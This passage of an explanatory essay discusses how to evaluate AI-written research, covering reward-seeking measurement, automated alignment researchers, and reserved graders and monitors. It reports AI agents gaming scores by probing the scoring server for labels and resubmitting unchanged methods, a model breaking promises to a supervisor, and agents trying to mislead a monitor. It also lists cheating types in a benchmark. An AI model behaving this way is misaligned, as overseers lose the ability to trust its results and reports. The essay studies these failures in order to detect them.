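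When Meta first published the work in September, one of the researchers, Jason Weston, wrote that they had solved the problem of "AI slop", or low-quality AI writing. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that this claim rested on 38 human judgements. In 18 of them, the researchers compared sections that the trained and untrained models had written for the researchers' own papers, without knowing which was which, and preferred the trained model's 16 times. In the other 20, which compared stories, they preferred the trained model's 19 times. These results are very unlikely to be chance. The bigger limitations are that the judges had designed the training, and that they compared the trained model with the untrained one rather than with the human originals, so their judgements don't test the assumption that the experts write better.

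Training also changed things that the rubrics didn't measure. In the stories, the average sentence grew from 13.4 words to 27.1, compared with 17.1 for the human authors. Adding a short program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths and punctuation brought the average down to 19.7 without lowering the rubric score. On Wikipedia articles, the method raised the model's score only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Li and colleagues suspect that the judge used in training was too weak.

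This method would be harder to apply to the working record, because published papers supply plenty of expert prose but experts rarely publish the logs and false starts behind it.

### Models that learn what graders want

A model can also learn what its grader looks for and aim directly for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls this reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves just like a model that shares the developers' aims, so ordinary tests can't distinguish the two.

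The researchers separated the two by changing what a model believes. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain coding style and that users, say, prefer the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. In its simplest form, the measure is

gap = (how often the first copy uses the style) − (how often the second copy does),

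which is positive if the model sides with the grader. To validate it, they trained three models to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests it found the user-pleasing model siding slightly with the grader.

They then applied it to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3, taken during a run of reinforcement learning without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late snapshots, while results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

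In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. When the late snapshot had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, it broke the promise 87% of the time. When it had learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants finished tasks, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early snapshot, the rates were 40% and 24%.

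These snapshots come from an older model and lacked safety training, so the percentages don't describe current products. But they show why high scores can mislead. A reward-seeker will do well in any test where it can guess what the grader wants, so its scores there are poor evidence of how it will behave when nothing is grading it. The working record is at risk too. Li and colleagues note that optimisation pressure on written reasoning can make it less useful for detecting misbehaviour.

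### Keeping a grader in reserve

An obvious precaution is to train with one grader and evaluate with another. Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family grade answers to tasks unlike those used in training, and tracks the gap between their scores. A gap that widens during training is a warning sign, but a judge that always scores five points too high does no harm, because it shifts every measurement equally.

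A steady gap between the two judges is weaker evidence that scores aren't inflated, because the judges may share errors. In the example with 100 reports, the chosen report had an average score of 85.5 and a true quality of 67.7. A second judge with independent errors would give such reports 67.7 on average. If its errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the first judge's, it would give them 76.6, and the gap would be only half of the inflation. *Checking the Checkers* describes a real case in which models trained against judges that reason before scoring also fooled the reserved judge.

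Changing the judge also does little if the rubric stays the same, because any model applying it is likely to miss faults that the criteria leave out. The reserve therefore needs its own criteria, like Meta's third rubric, or none at all. Judges without a rubric aren't a gold standard either, because in Meta's test they usually preferred the AI's sections to the experts'. This is also a reason to be cautious about the finding that such judges preferred the medical model as it was before training.

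A reserved grader becomes less reliable if developers use it to choose between training runs, just as test data do when researchers use them to choose between variants. It will stay informative for longer if developers consult it rarely and ignore small differences in its scores.

New expert checks avoid some of these problems, but they have to cover the work that selection or training produces. In the example where one report in 100 contains invented results, experts who checked 20 random reports would have an 82% chance of finding none with invented results. If they checked 20 selected reports, each the highest-scoring of 100, they would find about 13. They would also need to repeat the check after every round of training, because the next version of the agent may exploit a different weakness.

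## Can automated research develop and test these evaluations?

Testing a grader is laborious because someone has to plant faults, find stand-in tasks and mark fresh samples, and repeat this whenever the agents under evaluation change. Carlsmith argues that automated researchers, meaning AI agents that propose, run and analyse experiments with little human help, could do most of this work. He also argues that the evaluation methods these agents discovered would help people judge research that is now very hard to judge. He is writing about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, but the argument applies to any field where good work is hard to recognise.

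### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In the easiest cases, they only check whether a number improved. In what he calls normal science, such as biology, they ask vaguer questions, like whether an experiment was well designed, but can test the answers against further data or check the mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, they can only think and argue. The category depends on the available checks, not the kind of thinking involved. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions.

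His argument then runs as follows:

1. People have a good record of judging normal science, so they can probably judge automated researchers that do it.
2. Experiments on evaluation methods are normal science. If the experimenter knows the right answer, for example, a trial can show whether hearing two AIs debate helps a judge find it.
3. Automated researchers could run a huge number of these experiments, because experiments on AI models run at the speed of computers.
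4. People could then use the improved methods to judge conceptual research, and so automate that as well.

This may look circular, since designing a good evaluation seems to take conceptual work. Carlsmith replies that people wouldn't necessarily need to do much physics to build an AI that can do physics. He also aims only for research as good as that of the best human experts, and he first considers AIs that aren't trying to deceive their developers. A deceptive AI could behave well in every experiment and badly afterwards.

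The fourth step is the least secure because it assumes that methods that work on stand-in tasks will also work on the real ones. Carlsmith accepts that the experiments might show that even the best methods have limited success. He suggests ways to make the stand-ins more like conceptual work. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who can't spot them, and test whether a method helps those people spot them. They could also simulate a small civilisation, have agents forecast its future, and run the simulation to see who was right. The simulation would provide answers even to questions too hard for people, but its designers would have chosen which forces matter, which is much of what people disagree about in real futurism.

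### One turn of the loop

For process-based evaluation, an agent could start the loop by proposing a grader, such as a set of instructions for tracing every number in a paper back to the code that produced it. The agent would run this grader on several hundred working records, some with planted faults, and on stand-in tasks with known answers. It would then study the grader's mistakes, revise the instructions and try again, while other agents did the same with different ideas. A separate server would hold a hidden test set and score only the finalists. People would then audit the winning graders by reading some of the records those graders passed and some they flagged.

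The hidden set is necessary because the best of many graders will look better than it is. If 150 graders are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, the best of them will score about 85% on a set of 400 records.

### Recovering a performance gap

Anthropic has published two studies of automated researchers. In the first, from April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The weak model represents people, and the strong one represents an AI that is more capable than the people supervising it. The agents had to maximise the performance gap recovered (PGR):

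PGR = (method − weak baseline) / (strong ceiling − weak baseline).

The weak baseline is the weak model's score, and the strong ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If these are 60% and 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

The models had to decide which of two chat responses people preferred, or whether a maths solution or a program was correct. These are all grading tasks, so the agents were in effect developing graders with imperfect labels. But the labels covered only the quality of the result, so the graders were output-based.

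Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on the chat task and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, shared findings with the others and submitted predictions to a server that returned a PGR.

Some of the agents' methods resemble techniques described earlier. One, with a PGR of 0.93, rewarded the strong model for keeping the same preference when the order of the two responses was reversed, a coherence check that needs no labels. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, alternated between estimating the weak model's error rates and correcting its labels, much like Dawid and Skene's method for estimating accuracy from agreement.

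The methods transferred unevenly to maths and coding tasks. The researchers applied two of the best ones, changing only their settings. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained judgement, which was poor there.

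Anthropic also used its own training system to try one method on Claude Sonnet 4, and the half-point improvement was within the noise. The summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that scored 0.78 on chat. The failure is therefore weaker evidence against the best method than the summary implies.

### How the agents gamed the score

The researchers had removed all the labels from the agents' sandboxes, but the agents found other ways to raise their scores. On maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak model. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or grouped them by the model that wrote them and worked out which groups were more often correct.

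Agents also extracted labels from the scoring server. If an agent submits its predictions twice, changing only one answer, the version with the higher score contains the correct label. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure of. They also trained models from many random starting points, kept the luckiest, and used it to train the next generation. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

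Because the agents could submit as often as they liked, the chat test set became part of the development process. The 0.97 may therefore be inflated, and the 0.94 on maths is better evidence that the method works.

Testing on harder questions didn't expose the shortcuts on maths and code, because those questions contained the same patterns. Similarly, if one program plants the faults in both the development records and the hidden ones, a process-based grader could learn to recognise the patterns that program produces and do well on both sets. The hidden faults should come from different people or methods, and some should occur naturally.

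Human inspection seems to have worked in this study. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the maths and coding tasks. Wen and colleagues also report that understanding and verifying the agents' ideas took far less time than proposing them would have, though they expect both to get harder if agents optimise only for results.

### Letting benchmarks decide

The second study, from August 2026, moved from one problem to ten. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train faults such as deception and sycophancy out of small open models. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each proposed method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, followed by a score on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was

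share of the gap closed = (trained model − untrained model) / (perfect score − untrained model).

This resembles PGR with a perfect score as the ceiling. The agents maximised the geometric mean across benchmarks, so a method got zero overall if it failed to improve even one benchmark.

The original version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for exploiting flawed rewards) of the gap. On another benchmark that the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten faults. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains didn't generalise.

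The agents' best methods also beat every idea from 28 experienced safety researchers, whose ideas covered seven of the faults. This comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

The original version justified automating this work because fixes are tested against an objective benchmark rather than judged by a fallible human. The revised version refers instead to benchmarks or evaluations chosen in advance. The change is sensible because language models grade the responses on some of the benchmarks, and people still had to decide which benchmarks to trust. The researchers inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each benchmark. If 11% of a benchmark's examples were mislabeled, a random sample of 25 would still include no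 mislabeled examples about 5% of the time.

The check on general ability was also weak. The trained models became worse at following instructions for all ten faults, and their scores fell by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the faults. All the models still passed, because at these sample sizes the check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

Chen and colleagues ran a more independent test with Petri, a tool in which one AI invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the result. The agents' methods beat the untrained models in almost every comparison. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles, so the test would miss any misbehaviour that this model neither provokes nor recognises.

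In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best solution scored 65% on Petri, close to the 72% of the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. But the agent was now optimising the Petri score, which had previously served as an independent test, so the result is weaker evidence of better behaviour outside that test.

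### The process-based checks in the August study

Most of this evaluation covered the trained models, but Chen and colleagues also checked how the agents worked. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method. The system then froze the description so that the agent couldn't change it after seeing the results. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden steps, such as using benchmark data, and another compared the code with the description.

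Afterwards, a monitor read the complete working record of all 1,601 attempts, including the written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the suspicious ones in full and confirmed cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the model that approved its plans. Some attempts involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault.

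A grader that saw only the final scores couldn't have told a lucky resubmission from a real improvement. But the 39 cases are only those that the monitor found and the reviewer confirmed, so we don't know how many were missed. Planting cheats in some of the records would let researchers measure the detection rate. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### Has anyone automated the development of a process-based grader?

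No published study seems to have had automated researchers develop a process-based grader and test it on hidden records. In Anthropic's April study, the agents developed output-based graders. In its August study, the agents developed training methods, and people designed the monitors that examined their work.

The parts needed to automate the development and testing of process-based evaluations exist separately, and Li and colleagues have two of them. One is their search for rubrics that favour expert writing, in which a model developed a grader, though that grader evaluates finished text rather than the process that produced it.

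The same paper introduces HackBench, a test for process-based graders. The grader reads the full record of an automated research project and must identify the exact commands the agent used to cheat. The records come from real agents. Some contain cheating that occurred naturally, and others contain cheating that the researchers added. The cheating includes adding the test data to the training set, rewriting the code that calculates the score, and forcing predictions to match the known proportions of the test categories. The labels have been audited.

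HackBench would suit an automated loop well. Agents could propose monitors and receive a score for each, while the organisers kept some kinds of cheating hidden. A monitor that learned only from planted cases and then detected cheating that arose naturally would be more convincing than one that only scored higher on planted cases.

### Errors that reviewers don't catch

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that such a programme would produce trustworthy conclusions, even if the agents weren't trying to sabotage it. They consider a laboratory that uses its current AI to estimate the probability that the next one is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues its own aims. They give five reasons why errors would be harder to find in automated research than in human research.

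Training on human feedback optimises for approval, so it removes the errors that people notice and leaves the others. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors that reviewers can find and ten that they can't. After training, it makes two that they can find and still makes ten that they can't. The total has fallen from 110 to 12, but the share that reviewers can find has also fallen, from 91% to 17%.

Agents might make errors unlike human ones. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test what the experiment is about. A person would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to check. A model might also recognise the author of a text from clues that people can't perceive.

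**Correlated results.** Agents with the same weights and training data will tend to make the same choices. Both Anthropic studies found signs of this. In the August study, 98% of the methods that agents proposed against sycophancy used the same basic training approach. In the April study, agents soon converged on a few ideas unless they received different starting points. Even agents that pursue different ideas can share an assumption.

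One person would need about 20 working weeks to read all 1,601 method descriptions at half an hour each. Reviewers miss more when they hurry, and a larger body of research can contain more connections that nobody has noticed.

Agents may eventually rely on concepts that no person understands, in which case people would be unable to audit the winning ideas.

These problems affect some research more than others. Optimisation for approval matters less when an agent is rewarded for finding faults whose location is known, because the reward doesn't depend on persuading anyone. People do have to judge an agent's explanation of why its tests are relevant to the real task, so the problem is greater there.

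### Ten papers and one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues also argue that a safety assessment could be badly wrong even if every paper behind it were sound. In their example, an AI writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor isn't scheming. All ten assume the same theory of AI behaviour, so if that theory is wrong, they all fail.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose that the chance of scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers, and that an AI that isn't scheming passes every paper's test. A scheming AI passes a third of the time if the paper's assumption is right, and always if it is wrong. Each assumption has a 10% chance of being wrong. A scheming AI then passes any one test with probability 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.4. For *n* papers, the probability that it passes all the tests is

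- 0.4ⁿ if each paper has its own, independent assumption
- 0.9 × (1/3)ⁿ + 0.1 if all the papers share one assumption.

If this probability is *q* and the AI passes every test, the chance that it is scheming is *q* / (1 + *q*).

| Papers, all favourable | Chance of scheming, separate assumptions | Chance of scheming, one shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 3 | 6% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 9% |
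| 100 | Practically zero | 9% |

Each paper provides the same evidence in both columns, which differ only in how the assumptions are related. A reader who misjudged that relationship would underestimate the risk from ten papers by a factor of more than 800. A single good test of the shared assumption would help in a way that another 90 papers of the same kind wouldn't.

The same thing could happen with graders. Ten experiments might each show that a grader works well, while all of them depend on the assumption that planted faults are like natural ones. An automated laboratory could easily run a thousand such experiments, but testing graders on a few dozen natural faults would be more informative.

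Shared assumptions are harder to find than shared techniques. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can be dependent even if no two of them are correlated. These dependencies can also change suddenly. If a new AI learns to influence its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible becomes unreliable at once. A laboratory could combine fewer results by asking an agent to select the few most important papers, but it would then have to trust the agent's selection.

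### When agents write their own metrics

So far, people have mostly chosen the measures that agents optimise, such as PGR, which comes from a 2023 paper by Burns and colleagues. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to start proposing their own measures, and warn that a flaw in one would carry over into all research that optimises it.

The completion checker an agent wrote for its own use, which missed four planned experiments, is a small example. If a team of agents had used it, their reports would all have agreed and been wrong for the same reason.

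A measure for graders could fail in the same way. Suppose an agent ranks process-based graders by how often they agree with a panel of AI models. The top-ranked graders will share the panel's blind spots. Later agents may train on these graders' verdicts and pick up the same blind spots, even as every score rises.

### Where the loop has real feedback

The disagreement is mostly about the second step of Carlsmith's argument, which treats evaluation research as normal science. Bowkis and colleagues reply that tasks that look crisp contain many judgement calls. For example, an agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to create and how to interpret an ambiguous record. Carlsmith concedes part of this in a comment on his essay, saying that researchers must still understand what they want to measure well enough to notice that one measurement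 captures it better than another.

The answer therefore differs from one part of the loop to another.

| Part of the loop | Source of feedback | How it can become circular |
|---|---|---|
| Finding planted faults | A record of what was changed | Similar models plant the faults and look for them |
| Solving stand-in tasks | Known answers | The same agents decide whether the tasks resemble the real one |
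| Testing help for human judges | Known answers | AI judges replace the people |
| Choosing a measure | Later failures, if anyone notices them | An agent defines success and then achieves it |
| Combining many results | Outcomes, where there are any | The agents that combine the results share the assumptions behind them |

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so an automated laboratory might test thousands of debate formats on AI judges instead. But Carro and colleagues found that debate helped people correct their judgements more reliably than it helped weaker AI models, so the laboratory might choose a format that doesn't suit people. It could use AI judges to select promising formats and then test those with people, but only the first stage could include the huge number of experiments Carlsmith hopes for. The laboratory would also have to control for the judges' prior knowledge,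 since a judge who already knows the answer can make a useless method look good. Carro and colleagues recorded what each judge believed before the debate for this reason.

Automated research is most promising for faults that someone can define precisely and insert, such as leaked test data or numbers that don't match the logs. Agents could probably improve graders for these faults a lot, and testing the graders on an independent hidden set would show whether they had. Automated research is less promising for deciding whether an experiment answers the question it was designed to answer, because someone would first have to judge which experiments do. Agents can help people make that judgement, but running more experiments doesn't replace it.

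This objection is much stronger for decisions about deploying a dangerous AI than for most of the research that process-based graders would evaluate. If a grader passes a bad machine-learning paper, someone who builds on the paper may discover the mistake, and the developers can fix the grader. Bowkis and colleagues argue that nobody can rely on finding errors later when deciding whether to deploy a dangerous AI, since the first sign of an error could be a catastrophe.

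### Experiments that would test the objections

Bowkis and colleagues propose several experiments that could show how serious these problems are. In one, agents receive the notes, meeting records and code from a finished research project that wasn't in their training data, and continue the project from partway through. Comparing the agents with people would show how well the agents make research decisions. The same material could test a process-based grader, by checking whether it gives higher ratings to the decisions that later worked out, though a sensible decision can fail through bad luck.

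Another experiment tests whether agents can combine related evidence, using sets of correlated events with known outcomes. Suppose a party has an 80% chance of winning each of ten seats. If the results are independent, it wins all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If one national swing decides every seat, the probability is 80%. Scoring such forecasts over many elections would show whether an agent recognises dependence. Failure would be a clear warning, but success would be less informative about research, because the links between seats are well known, whereas pieces of research evidence can be linked by a hidden assumption.

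A third proposal would replace a large body of papers with a few new studies that capture their findings. The score would be how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from the new studies. This would give human reviewers much less to read. But the score measures fidelity to the original papers, so if they all shared a mistake, new studies that repeated it would score well. It would be harder for such studies to score well if the agent also had to predict the results of new experiments.

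The most direct test of undetected errors is a contest in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with the help of other agents. Because the errors are planted across a body of research instead of in a single project, they could include a false assumption that many of the papers share. If the reviewers missed most of the errors, a laboratory would have good reason not to rely on similar reviews of its own research. Finding nearly all of them would be weaker evidence that such reviews are reliable, because an agent that hides errors on request may choose different ones from those that survive training on human approval.
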